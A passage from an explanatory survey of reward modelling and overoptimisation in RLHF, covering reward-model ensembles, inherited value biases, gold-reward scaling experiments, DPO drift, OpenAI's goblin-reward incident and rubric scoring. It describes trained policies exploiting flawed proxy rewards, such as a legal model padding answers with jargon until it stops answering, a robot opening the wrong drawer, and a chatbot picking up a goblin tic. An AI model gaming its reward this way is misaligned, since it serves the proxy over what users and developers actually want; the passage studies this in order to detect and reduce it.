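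Later work has found similar variation. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) trained reward models with five different seeds. Their overall scores on the benchmark RewardBench 2 varied by only about 0.011, but their scores on the part that tests subtle differences in preference varied by 0.072. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan, 2025) trained ten final scoring layers on top of one shared, frozen language model. Even these layers disagreed about the gap in score between the preferred and rejected answers. Adding a constant to all of a layer's scores would leave that gap unchanged, so the layers differed by more than a constant, though some may have used a wider scale than others.

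### Combining several reward models

If reward models make different mistakes, a developer can train several and combine their scores in an ensemble. Bradley–Terry scores have no fixed zero point, so the developer must first give the members a common one. Otherwise, if the ensemble uses the lowest score, a member that scored every answer to a question 5 points higher than the rest would almost never determine the result. Eisenstein and colleagues set a common zero point by adding a small penalty during training that pulls the scores of the two answers in each pair towards a sum of zero.

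The rule for combining the scores determines how much low scores from a minority of members affect the result. For example, eight of ten members might give a suspicious answer 2 points and the other two give it −3, while all ten give a plain answer 0.5.

| Rule | Suspicious answer | Plain answer | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 2 | 0.5 | Suspicious |
| Mean | 1 | 0.5 | Suspicious |
| Mean minus standard deviation | −1 | 0.5 | Plain |
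| Minimum | −3 | 0.5 | Plain |

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that the mean and the minimum are the two extremes of a single formula:

combined score = −β × ln(average of exp(−score/β))

A very large β gives the mean of the members' scores, and a β close to zero gives the minimum. Hahami and colleagues use the same β as the KL penalty, though a developer could choose a separate value. If the members' scores follow a bell curve, the formula simplifies to the mean minus the variance divided by 2β. If they don't, this shortcut can give a score that is much too low. With β at 0.1, it gives the suspicious answer −19, although no member scored that answer below −3. The full formula gives −2.8. Hahami and colleagues still recommend the shortcut for small ensembles, because it is hard to tell the shape of the distribution from a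 handful of scores. Their paper is theoretical and does not test the recommendation.

Eisenstein and colleagues compared the rules using five-member ensembles. They used best-of-64 sampling for summaries and best-of-32 for helpfulness, and counted how often a larger reward model scored the chosen answer above one from the starting policy.

| Largest reward models | Summaries: same pretraining | Summaries: different pretraining | Helpfulness: same pretraining | Helpfulness: different pretraining |
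|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 87.3% | 90.0% | 80.5% | 81.6% |
| Median | 86.7% | 88.9% | 79.0% | 79.8% |
| Mean minus standard deviation | 87.2% | 89.5% | 78.8% | 79.7% |
| Minimum | 86.8% | 88.3% | 78.8% | 79.2% |

A single reward model scored 85.3% on summaries and 77.9% on helpfulness. Every ensemble did better, and varying the pretraining helped more than varying the seeds used after pretraining. The rule for combining scores mattered less, and the plain mean did best here. Cautious rules had a slight advantage only with smaller reward models on the summaries.

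The larger reward model was trained on the same comparisons and could share the ensemble's errors, so the researchers also used PaLM 2, a language model that was not trained on them, to judge the answers. Its judgments also favoured ensembles, but they showed more cases in which further reinforcement learning made answers worse. Separate pretraining runs take a lot of compute, so the most effective kind of ensemble is the hardest to build for a large model.

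### Errors that every member shares

An ensemble can't correct a mistake that all its members make. In the helpfulness task, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the data were lists. After reinforcement learning with an ensemble, about half of the policy's answers were lists. The Reddit summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the posts. In a third task, which rewarded factual consistency with a news article, summaries became shorter and included fewer numbers, presumably because fewer details leave fewer chances to be wrong. Policies trained on individual members of the ensemble changed in similar ways. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles estimate uncertainty well for answers near the boundary between good and bad, but that far from the rated examples all the members may extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

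Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, give a formula for how much averaging can help. If each of J members has an error variance of σ², and the average correlation between their errors is ρ, then

error variance of the mean = σ² × (1/J + ρ × (J − 1)/J)

Averaging five reward models cuts the error variance by 80% if their errors are independent, but by only 40% if the errors have a correlation of 0.5. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of models would cut it by only half. In one test, four reward models were equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones.

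Disagreement between members cannot reveal a shared error either. If every member overrates lists by 3 points, the scores look exactly as they would if lists really were worth 3 points more. Afrin and Shihab prove that no calculation on the scores alone can distinguish these cases. A developer needs outside evidence, such as answers that a program can check.

In their main comparison, a very small language model wrote 32 such answers to each of 120 school mathematics problems, and five reward models scored them. About 37% of the problems had at least one correct answer, but choosing the answer with the highest mean score gave a correct one on only 10.0% of the problems. The other rules for combining scores ranged from 7.5% to 10.8%, and none was clearly better than the mean. Using all five reward models instead of one raised the rate by 2.8 percentage points on average. Only 3% of the language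 model's answers were correct, so this was an unusually hard test of selection.

Banerjee and colleagues penalize the policy more for moving towards answers whose scores vary between members, rather than lowering uncertain scores. In a simulation with three possible answers, ordinary training left the policy worse than it started 39% of the time, compared with 0.15% for their method. They also prove that the method never raises this risk, but may give up some improvement when the scores happen to be accurate. The proof assumes that errors are independent and average out to zero, so it does not cover a bias that all the members share.

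### Values inherited from the language model

Reward models can share errors that come from the language model they are built on. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) looked for such errors without choosing test answers in advance. They had ten leading public reward models score every token in their vocabularies as a reply to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" That was about 128,000 tokens for models built on Meta's Llama 3 and 256,000 for those built on Google's Gemma 2. One developer had used the same preference data to train reward models on both. The Gemma version gave its highest scores to variants of "Love", and the Llama version to variants of "Freedom".

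In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) tested whether this was part of a pattern. They used a psychology dictionary that sorts words into agency (individual goals such as success and freedom) and communion (relationships such as love and friendship). Across 27 ways of asking for the best thing, Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher and communion words lower than Gemma-based ones did. The differences reversed when the question asked for the worst thing. They were medium-sized by the usual statistical standard. On average, the ten highest-scoring tokens included five communion words and no agency words for the Gemma group, compared with 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words for the Llama group.

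The language models that the reward models were built from already showed the same difference. In both the pretrained and instruction-trained versions, Llama gave relatively more probability to agency words and Gemma to communion words. The comparison also covered instruction-trained models from 1 to 70 billion parameters. In all 21 pairings of a Llama model with a Gemma one, the Llama model gave "Freedom" more probability relative to "Love" than the Gemma model did.

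To rule out other explanations, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models on a small Llama and a small Gemma with identical data and settings. With about 77,000 comparisons from the Skywork data set, the gap between the two models was widest at the start, narrowed during the first third of training, and then stopped narrowing. They repeated the experiment with 13,000 to 106,000 comparisons from a different source. The source made little difference, but more data reduced the gap, and it took roughly 100,000 comparisons to bring the two models close together.

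That figure is not a general threshold. A reward model built on Qwen, a Chinese language model, favoured communion even more strongly than Gemma's, and it still differed from the other two after 106,000 comparisons. Another team's Llama and Gemma reward models still differed strikingly after more than 630,000. That team's training method was designed to preserve the language model's ability to write, and it may also have preserved the model's leanings.

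Neither "love" nor "freedom" is a wrong answer, and typical preference data probably contain few comparisons that would favor one over the other, so both kinds of reward model could fit the data well. The researchers did not train policies on these reward models, so the effect on a chatbot's longer answers is unknown. However, earlier searches for high-scoring replies of several tokens had found similar patterns. A developer who picks a reward model's base model for its accuracy, or to match the policy, may therefore also be choosing some of the values it will reward.

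## Optimising beyond the rated data: the gold reward experiments

Training a policy changes which answers the reward model has to score. Suppose one in 10,000 of the old policy's answers is of some unusual kind, and developers collect 100,000 comparisons between pairs of its answers. Only about 20 of the 200,000 rated answers will be of that kind, too few to teach the reward model much about them. If the reward model scores such answers 5 points too high, training with β at 0.5 multiplies their odds by e^10, or about 22,000, and they become 69% of the new policy's answers. The reward model is then extrapolating from about 20 examples when it scores most of the new policy's answers.

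To see how much harm this does, researchers have to measure true quality at many points during optimisation, which would take a huge number of human ratings. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) avoided collecting these ratings by using a large reward model in place of human raters.

### How the experiment worked

The gold model, whose scores counted as the truth, was a 6-billion-parameter reward model from OpenAI's earlier work on following instructions. The researchers used it to label the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs. They trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on 90% of these labels and kept the rest for testing. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter language model against each proxy, using either best-of-n sampling or PPO without a KL penalty, and scored the results with the gold model.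 They shifted all scores so that the language model's average before optimisation was zero.

The gold reward first rose and then fell, while the proxy reward kept rising. For example, among ten answers to the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", a small proxy scored "A sponge" highest. Among 100 answers, it scored one about a tornado highest. The tornado answer had a higher proxy score than "A sponge" (0.90 against 0.23) but a lower gold score (−0.34 against 0.48).

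Averaged over many prompts, the gold reward followed simple curves. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the new policy and the old one. Then

best-of-n: gold reward = d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: gold reward = d(a − b·ln d)

The constants a and b differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy. Roughly, a sets the early gain and b sets how quickly further optimisation reduces it. The second formula has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it is probably inaccurate very close to that point.

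The gold reward peaks where the slope of the curve is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is a − 2b·d, so the peak is at d = a/(2b), where the gold reward is a²/(4b). For reinforcement learning, the slope is a − b − b·ln d, so the peak is at d = e^(a/b − 1), where the gold reward is b·e^(a/b − 1). Past the peak, the gold reward falls back to its starting value at d = a/b for best-of-n and d = e^(a/b) for reinforcement learning. Since KL is d squared, the KL at this point is four times its value at the peak for best-of-n and about 7.4 times for reinforcement learning.

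For best-of-n, we can calculate the KL exactly if no two answers have the same score. Let u be the share of the old policy's answers that score below a given answer. Under the old policy every value of u between 0 and 1 is equally likely, while the best of n answers has the density n·u^(n−1). The KL is the average logarithm of that density, which is ln n plus (n − 1) times the average of ln u. For the best of n answers, ln u averages −1/n, so

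KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

With n = 16 this gives 2.77 − 0.94, or 1.84, and with n = 1,000 it gives 5.91. The last column below uses invented constants, a = 1 and b = 0.25.

| n | KL | d | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 150 | 4.02 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results only up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. That prediction is better evidence for the formula than a good fit to data they already had. They chose the reinforcement learning formula by trying several and keeping the one that fitted and extrapolated best.

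Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n to reach the same gold reward, so equal KL does not mean equal optimisation across different methods. The two methods looked more alike when compared at the same proxy score, though reinforcement learning reached a higher peak gold reward.

### More data and larger models

With larger proxies, the gold reward peaked higher and at a larger d. Under reinforcement learning, the coefficient a was about the same for proxies of every size, while b fell smoothly as proxy size increased. A small fall in b can have a large effect. When a is 1, reducing b from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak from d = 2.7 to d = 4.5 and raises the gold reward at the peak by about a third.

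Training on more comparisons also helped, but only above about 2,000. Below that, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Training on the same 2,000 comparisons four times made no difference to the gold reward, whereas collecting four times as many improved it substantially.

A larger policy did not exploit the proxy more. The policy with 6 billion parameters gave better answers before optimisation than the one with 1.2 billion and improved less, but their gold scores peaked at nearly the same KL, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was similar. Gao and colleagues tested only these two sizes. Neither model could deliberately manipulate its reward model, and Gao and colleagues warn that their formulas may fail for models that can.

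### What a simulated human leaves out

The gold model always labels the answer it scores higher as the better one, while human raters contradict themselves and one another. The gold model also shares the GPT-3 architecture with the proxies, so they may make some of the same mistakes, which would make the proxies look more reliable than they would be with human raters.

The experiment also leaves out any difference between what raters choose and what people want. A gold model trained on human ratings has its own errors. From 30,000 answers to the riddle, the proxy selected one calling a pothole "a structural vulnerability that allows water to penetrate its cavity". The gold model scored this answer 0.55, higher than the sponge. Gold reward can therefore fall without quality falling, and the fitted constants may not carry over to real raters. But the same rise and fall can happen with real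 ratings. OpenAI's garbled gymnastics summary came from optimising against a reward model trained on them.

### Why the gold reward falls

The simplest model of an imperfect reward is

proxy score = true quality + error

Suppose that quality and error are independent, follow bell curves and average zero, with variances V and E. Then answers with a proxy score of s have an average quality of

s × V / (V + E)

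If V is 1 and E is 0.5, answers that score 3 have an average quality of 2. Selecting for high scores partly selects for errors that happen to raise the score, so the chosen answers are worse than their scores suggest. But a higher score still means higher quality on average.

Training with a KL penalty has the same effect. It raises average quality to V/β and the KL to (V + E)/(2β²), so quality grows in proportion to d. This matches the a·d term in both formulas, but independent, normally distributed errors cannot produce the b term that makes the gold reward fall.

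Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers are better throughout the rated data, the proxy may learn to reward length and keep doing so after extra length stops helping. The size and direction of its error then depend on the answer.

Errors that average zero at every level of quality can also prevent improvement. In an example adapted from *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024), answer quality follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The proxy is exactly right about very good and very bad answers, but its error has a standard deviation of 2 for answers within 1 point of average. Very high scores go almost entirely to mediocre answers with large positive errors, so selecting only the highest-scoring answers yields few excellent ones.

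A correlation between quality and error is not always harmful. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) prove that if both are normally distributed and quality varies more than error, selecting answers with higher scores keeps raising quality even when the two are correlated. They also construct a case in which rare, very large errors tend to occur on poor answers, so stricter selection eventually drives quality to its minimum.

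### Rare but enormous errors

Kwa and colleagues show that a KL penalty can fail completely if the errors in the proxy reward have a heavy tail, meaning that the chance of an error above t shrinks more slowly than any exponential as t grows. A policy can then earn a very high proxy reward, with almost no increase in KL divergence, by giving a few extremely overrated answers slightly more often.

Suppose the old policy's chance of giving an answer with an error above t is 1/t³. A new policy gives such answers with probability 10/t and otherwise behaves as before. This raises the average error by at least 10, because the extra answers are overrated by at least t each. The table compares the KL between the two policies with the KL for an exponential tail, where the old policy's chance is e^(−t).

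| Errors made more common | New share of answers | KL, heavy tail | KL, exponential tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| Above 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

With the heavy tail, the KL can be as small as we like while the proxy reward rises by 10 or more. True quality hardly changes, because nearly all the answers stay the same. With the exponential tail, the same gain always requires a KL of about 10.

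Kwa and colleagues also prove that weakening the KL penalty raises true quality without limit if quality and error are independent, neither has a heavy tail, and quality has no upper limit. Their negative result shows only that bad policies with a high reward and low KL exist. Training may not find them.

The reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested did not appear to have heavy tails. The scores that one of them, Starling 7B-alpha, gave to 16,000 texts written by a Llama model roughly followed a bell curve. An automated search for overrated strings of tokens found one scoring 2.24, against an average of 0.33. But the Llama model was so unlikely to write this string that getting it to do so 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of 13 from the original model, and would raise the average score by only about 0.02. Although the search covered a tiny part of the possible texts, Kwa and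 colleagues think that a link between error and quality, rather than heavy tails, probably explains the decline that Gao's team saw.

Capping the reward would rule out heavy tails, but it causes problems when outcomes really can have very large values. An agent trading stocks for a capped reward would have no reason to prefer a large loss to a ruinous one if both hit the cap.

With heavy-tailed errors, even a measure that tracks quality closely may be unsafe to optimise hard. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) suggests that selecting a smaller share of candidates than √(1/ρ² − 1) can be counterproductive, where ρ is the correlation between the measure and the goal. By this rule, one could select as little as the top half or so at a correlation of 0.9, and about the top 14% at 0.99. Best-of-16 sampling keeps roughly the top 6%, which would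 require a correlation of 0.998.

### Why a low error rate is not enough

Developers usually judge a reward model by its error on rated data, but they care about regret, the true value lost by using the policy trained with that model instead of the best available one. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri et al., 2025) shows that low error on the rated data does not guarantee low regret.

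A reward model can do well on a test set and still lead to a bad policy. Suppose all answers are equally good except for one in a million, which is terrible. The reward model scores the ordinary answers correctly but scores the terrible ones 10 points higher. A test on 10,000 typical answers would probably include no terrible ones, so the reward model would look perfect. But with β at 0.5, training multiplies the odds of a terrible answer by e^20, about 485 million, and the policy then gives one 99.8% of the time.

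*How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (Higuchi, Kawata and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about errors where the reward is high. It analyses a way of fitting reward models that gives high-reward examples exponentially more weight, since these matter most to the trained policy. Because the true rewards are unknown, in practice the weights have to come from another imperfect reward model, whose mistakes add to the error. The analysis covers a simplified mathematical setting and does not test language models.

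### A legal model that stopped answering

In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) trained the language model Qwen3-8B on 16 kinds of yes-or-no legal question. Their proxy was a handwritten formula that rewarded case citations, legal jargon and length, but not correct answers. During training with GRPO, the proxy reward rose from −0.5 to 1.7, while the true reward stayed near zero.

The true reward stayed flat while accuracy on 320 test questions fell from 50.0% to 7.2%, mostly because the share of responses with a properly formatted answer fell from 90.0% to 10.9%. The true reward gave 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for none, so a model that guesses at random and a model that never answers both average zero.

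The model may have left out answers because it ran out of room, rather than because it learned to avoid committing itself. Sahoo and Shenk prompted it to put its answer last, cut off every response at 256 tokens, and used a proxy that rewarded more words than would fit. Responses grew until they filled the limit, leaving little or no room for an answer. The researchers say that testing the trained model with a higher limit would distinguish the two explanations. They ran the training only once. Because their proxy was a fixed formula, the experiment also cannot show how often learned reward models fail in this way.

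### A robot that opened the wrong drawer

The usual warning sign of overoptimisation is a fall in true performance, but in *CRITICHACK*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) describe a failure that grows while true performance improves. They told a simulated robot to open the middle drawer of a cabinet and trained it with Robometer, a reward model that scores camera images of the robot at work.

| Reward used in training | Change in success | Change in wrong-drawer failures |
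|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 points | +10.9 points |
| True task completion | +13.9 | +1.6 |
| Robometer on corrected images | +14.1 | +1.9 |

Before training, the robot succeeded in 17.2% of attempts and opened the wrong drawer in 14.1%. Most of the other attempts achieved little. Robometer's average score was 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-drawer failures and 0.32 across all attempts. Training with a KL penalty multiplies the odds of each outcome by an exponential of its score, so both successes and wrong-drawer failures replaced the low-scoring attempts, even though wrong-drawer failures scored slightly lower than successes.

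The reward model's overall accuracy also looked good because most failures were easy to recognise. Given one success and one failure, it scored the success higher 85% of the time, but only 54% of the time when the failure involved the wrong drawer.

The trained policies behaved similarly on a physical robot, where wrong-drawer failures rose from 8.3% to 24.2% of trials and success rose from 10.8% to 17.5%.

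Luo and colleagues propose a check that developers can run before training to predict whether a failure will become more common. The developer lets the starting policy attempt the task, labels the outcomes, and tests whether the failure scores higher on average than the outcomes it could replace. The check predicted correctly in all nine of their studies, and in seven they made the prediction before training. In a block-stacking task, it identified the one arrangement of three in which wrong-block stacks would become more common, and in that arrangement they rose from 20% to 69%. The check needs at most 512 attempts, about a tenth of a training run, but the developer has to know which failure to look for.

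Their fix uses the simulator to return every object the instruction doesn't mention to its original place, then has Robometer score the new images. The wrong drawer now looks as it did at the start, and the average score for opening it falls from 0.61 to 0.19, below the average for all attempts. A similar fix for chatbots is hard to imagine, because nobody can reset the irrelevant parts of an essay so neatly.

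### Stopping early and penalising KL

Early stopping would avoid the decline if developers knew where the peak was. Gao and colleagues could see the peak because they had the gold reward. A developer without one has to pay people to judge the policy at several checkpoints. The stopping point does not have to be exact, since the curve is nearly flat around its peak. In the invented best-of-n example, going from 150 answers to 1,000 loses only 5% of the gain. For the robot, stopping early would have reduced wrong-drawer failures but not prevented them, because they increased with KL at every checkpoint.

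In the gold reward experiments, a KL penalty worked much like early stopping. At any given KL, the gold reward was about the same with or without the penalty, but the proxy reward was higher with it. The penalty therefore made the proxy score more misleading without measurably improving quality. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on their training settings. A penalty can still help keep a policy near its starting point, but choosing its weight requires outside evidence about where quality peaks.

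Combining several reward models can also delay the decline, as long as they do not share the same errors.

### Collecting fresh ratings

Retraining the reward model on fresh ratings, as developers commonly do, should postpone the decline. Gao and colleagues estimate the benefit by splitting a distance d into k equal rounds. If a and b stay the same and each round starts again at zero distance, the total is

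k × (d/k) × (a − b·ln(d/k)) = d(a − b·ln d) + b·d·ln k

The last term is the gain from retraining. With b at 0.5 and d at 3, two rounds add about 1.0 to the gold reward and four add 2.1. The a term does not change, so retraining does not correct for ordinary noise in the scores. The formula also makes the peak k times as far away and k times as high, which cannot continue indefinitely. Gao and colleagues expect the formula to fail when the rounds become very short, but they did not test it.

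Fresh ratings cover the answers the policy now gives, but they still carry any bias that the raters share.

Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, consider retraining the whole reward model in every round too computationally demanding. To reduce the computation, their method gives the reward model access to the policy's internal activations and updates only a small part of the reward model as training proceeds. This raised win rates by 5.2 to 8.0 percentage points on a chatbot benchmark and by 6.3 points on Reddit summaries. But the method uses no new human ratings. It treats the answer the reward model scores highest in each group as preferred and the lowest-scoring answer as rejected. If the reward model confidently overrates a bad answer, the update may reinforce the mistake.

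### Training without a separate reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the policy on the comparisons themselves. It starts from the exact solution for the best policy under a KL penalty, which we can rearrange to give the reward:

r(x, y) = β × ln(new(y | x) / old(y | x)) + β × ln Z(x)

When we put this into the Bradley–Terry loss, the Z(x) terms cancel. That leaves

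loss = −log σ(β × ln(new(chosen)/old(chosen)) − β × ln(new(rejected)/old(rejected)))

The policy now contains its own implicit reward model. This makes training simpler and reduces the compute it needs, but the comparisons still cover only a tiny share of possible answers.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) tested DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, on the Reddit summaries. It used language models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters and seven values of β, and GPT-4 compared their summaries with human-written ones. Quality again rose and then fell as KL grew. With weak penalties, the policies often peaked after a quarter of the data and then got worse. Larger models declined less, and the largest showed little or no decline when trained with IPO. Correcting for length changed the curve but did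 not prevent the fall.

Gao's formula for reinforcement learning fitted these results well, with GPT-4's win rates in place of the gold reward. A simple quadratic in d fitted about equally well, so the results support the claim that win rates rise and then fall as d increases more than they support the exact formula.

Rafailov and colleagues explain the decline with an example of three answers. One rater prefers the first to the second, another prefers the second to the first, and nobody rates the third. If the old policy gave the first two equally often, the DPO loss is lowest whenever the new policy also gives them equally often. The loss is the same whether the new policy gives each of them half the time, or gives each 1% of the time and the unrated answer 98% of the time. In ordinary RLHF, the KL penalty would discourage the second policy unless the reward model overrated the third answer.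 The DPO loss depends only on the rated answers and has no separate penalty to discourage it. When the researchers trained small networks on a slightly larger artificial problem, all three methods moved substantial probability to answers that nobody had rated.

Later work tries to control this drift by adjusting the strength of the penalty. *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes humped curves as common among direct methods. Its version of DPO reached a higher peak than the original.

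## Writing the objective down: the goblin reward and scoring by rubric

DPO, like ordinary reward modelling, infers the objective from comparisons. In the earlier example, the comparisons could not show whether raters valued correct answers or citations. A developer could resolve this underspecification by writing an explicit rule, such as "two points for a correct answer, none for a citation". But something still has to turn the rule into scores, and those scores may depend on features that are not in the rule.

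### The goblin reward

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (April 2026) traces why its models had started talking about goblins to a "Nerdy" personality that ChatGPT users could select. The personality's system prompt described a playful, wise mentor who would "undercut pretension through playful use of language", and the parts OpenAI published do not mention goblins. During reinforcement learning, OpenAI used a separate reward signal to encourage this personality.

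The first clear signs came in November 2025, when users complained that GPT-5.1 was overfamiliar. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked colleagues to include the words in a check of the model's verbal tics. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and "gremlin" by 52%, which did not seem alarming at the time. Mentions rose further with GPT-5.4, and a new analysis found them concentrated among users of the Nerdy personality. That personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions, so mentions were about 78 times as frequent there as elsewhere.

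To find the cause, OpenAI used its coding agent, Codex, to compare training answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same tasks that contained neither. The Nerdy reward stood out because it tended to score the answers with either word higher in 76.2% of the audited data sets.

OpenAI has not published the size of this bonus or how it built the reward, so we cannot tell whether human ratings, written criteria or an AI judge introduced the error. A small bonus could have been enough. Suppose one answer in a thousand mentions a goblin and the reward scores those answers 0.3 points higher. With β at 0.1, training multiplies their odds by e^3, or about 20, so roughly one answer in fifty then mentions a goblin.

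Playfulness is also hard to score. *Comedic Fool's Gold* (2026) tested rewards for humour in conversation and found that shuffled nonsense could pass a check for surprise. A fluency score detected the nonsense, but the combined reward also rejected some witty replies.

### How the habit spread

The Nerdy reward applied only to answers written under the Nerdy prompt, yet goblins also became more common in answers written without that prompt. OpenAI tracked both rates during training and found that they rose by nearly the same proportion. If mentions rose from 1% to 5% of Nerdy answers, for example, they might rise from 0.02% to 0.1% of the others, so the habit could spread while remaining concentrated in Nerdy answers.

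The reward wrongly favoured creature words as a sign of nerdiness. Their spread to other users was a separate failure in how the policy generalised. Even if Nerdy users had liked goblins and the reward had measured their taste perfectly, the policy could still have mentioned goblins to other users who did not want them.

Later training probably made this worse. OpenAI reuses some of a model's answers as examples for it to imitate. Rewarded answers contained the tic, so the model produced it more often. Some of the model's answers then became training examples, which made it even more likely to produce the tic. A search of GPT-5.5's examples found many mentions of goblins and gremlins, and suspiciously many of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

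OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words from the training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and it used the words more than GPT-5.4 did, despite launching without the Nerdy personality. As a stopgap, OpenAI added an instruction to Codex that banned talk of goblins, pigeons and other creatures unless "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the user's query (quoted in The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*).

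Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, studied this kind of spread in two small language models. They taught the models four behaviours, including mentioning goblins, under 15 system prompts, then tested them under other prompts. A behaviour tended to spread further when the training prompt produced internal activations similar to those the model had with no system prompt. After goblin training under "You are a helpful assistant", Llama-3.1-8B mentioned goblins in 60.1% of answers under that prompt and 50.5% under others. After training under a "playful mentor" prompt, the gap between the training prompt and the others was much larger, at about 62 percentage points.

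Despite that second result, a habit of mentioning goblins that is trained into a nerdy personality may also appear outside it. When the researchers first taught a model to mention goblins with no system prompt, and then continued the training under a special prompt, the average gap shrank from 63.5 points to 4.8. OpenAI's reuse of answers may have had a similar effect if it made goblins part of the default personality.

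Zhao and colleagues limited the spread by adding a KL penalty for changing the model's answers when it had no system prompt. Llama still learned to mention goblins in 64.0% of answers under the helpful-assistant prompt, but the rate under other prompts fell from 50.5% to 6.1%. These experiments trained the model to imitate example answers and did not use reinforcement learning. The penalty also doesn't correct the reward, so Nerdy users would still have seen goblins in their answers.

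### How a rubric produces a score

A rubric reward makes the scoring itself explicit. A developer writes criteria for a good answer, and an AI judge, usually a language model with grading instructions, checks them one by one. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, calculate

reward = total weight of the criteria met / total weight of all criteria

Essential criteria in the rubric have a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3 and pitfalls 0.9. Each pitfall is worded as a mistake to avoid, so an answer that avoids the mistake earns the weight.

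Here is an invented rubric for scoring two answers to someone whose bicycle tyre keeps going flat. One answer is short and sound, and the other is long and thorough but recommends pumping the tyre well beyond its maximum pressure.

| Criterion | Weight | Short answer | Long answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says to check inside the tyre for sharp objects | 1.0 | Yes | Yes |
| Explains how to find the hole in the inner tube | 0.7 | No | Yes |
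| Suggests carrying a spare tube | 0.3 | No | Yes |
| Avoids unsafe advice | 0.9 | Yes | No |
| Weight earned, out of 2.9 | | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| Reward | | 0.66 | 0.69 |

The judge has made no mistakes, but the unsafe answer wins. Raising the weight on safety above 1.0 would reverse the result, as would adding a fifth criterion that gave 0.3 points for brevity. The short answer would also win if the judge decided that "find the hole and patch it" counts as an explanation, which would raise its reward to 0.90. Anyone can see and dispute these decisions, which is an advantage over an ordinary reward model, but people or models still have to make them.

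### Who chooses, weighs and reads the criteria

Having experts write criteria for every question is expensive, so Gunjal and colleagues had language models write 7 to 20 criteria from a reference answer to each question. A fixed list of generic criteria, such as "response is concise", worked less well because it missed what each question required. They also compared sources of criteria by training policies on medical questions and testing them on HealthBench, a benchmark of clinical conversations scored with rubrics written by doctors. Policies scored 35.9% when trained with model-written criteria based on reference answers, 34.8% with human-written criteria, and 32.0% with model-written criteria produced without reference answers.

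Weights are hard to set by hand. Gunjal and colleagues got their best overall results by showing the judge the whole rubric and asking for a single score from 1 to 10. This avoids choosing numerical weights but leaves the judge to decide how to trade the criteria off against each other. *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (2026) identifies the same gap in constitutions, which are lists of principles for a model's behaviour. When two principles conflict, a judge has to decide which takes priority, and the constitution may not include a ranking.

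Judges also read the same rule differently. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) had three models check 5,000 answers against OpenAI's published rules for model behaviour. Claude 4 Sonnet found problems in 48.1% of the answers, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 36.5% and o3 in 35.5%. Their agreement was 0.42 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Most disagreements came from interpreting the rules differently rather than from missing something. For example, the judges differed over whether a deliberately partial set of facts breaks a rule about being factual. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found that a judge's default reading of a rule, broad or narrow, depends on both the model and the rule.

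More detailed rules would help, but they would also need interpretation. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) asks what a developer has told a model by instructing it to be "just". It recommends supplementing principles with human decisions on varied cases, much as courts use precedents. That is sensible, but it again requires choosing whose decisions count and generalising from a limited set of examples.

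### Fitting weights to a constitution

In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) estimated the weights instead of setting them by hand. They used Claude Opus 4.7 to turn Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models into 329 criteria, such as whether an answer overstates its certainty. Many rarely came up in their tests, so they worked with 89.

Three open models, Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and GPT-OSS 20B, each scored a set of candidate answers on these criteria. Each model also read the full constitution and picked the answer that best followed it, then the best of the rest, until it had ranked them all. The researchers fitted

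reward = sum of weight × score over the criteria

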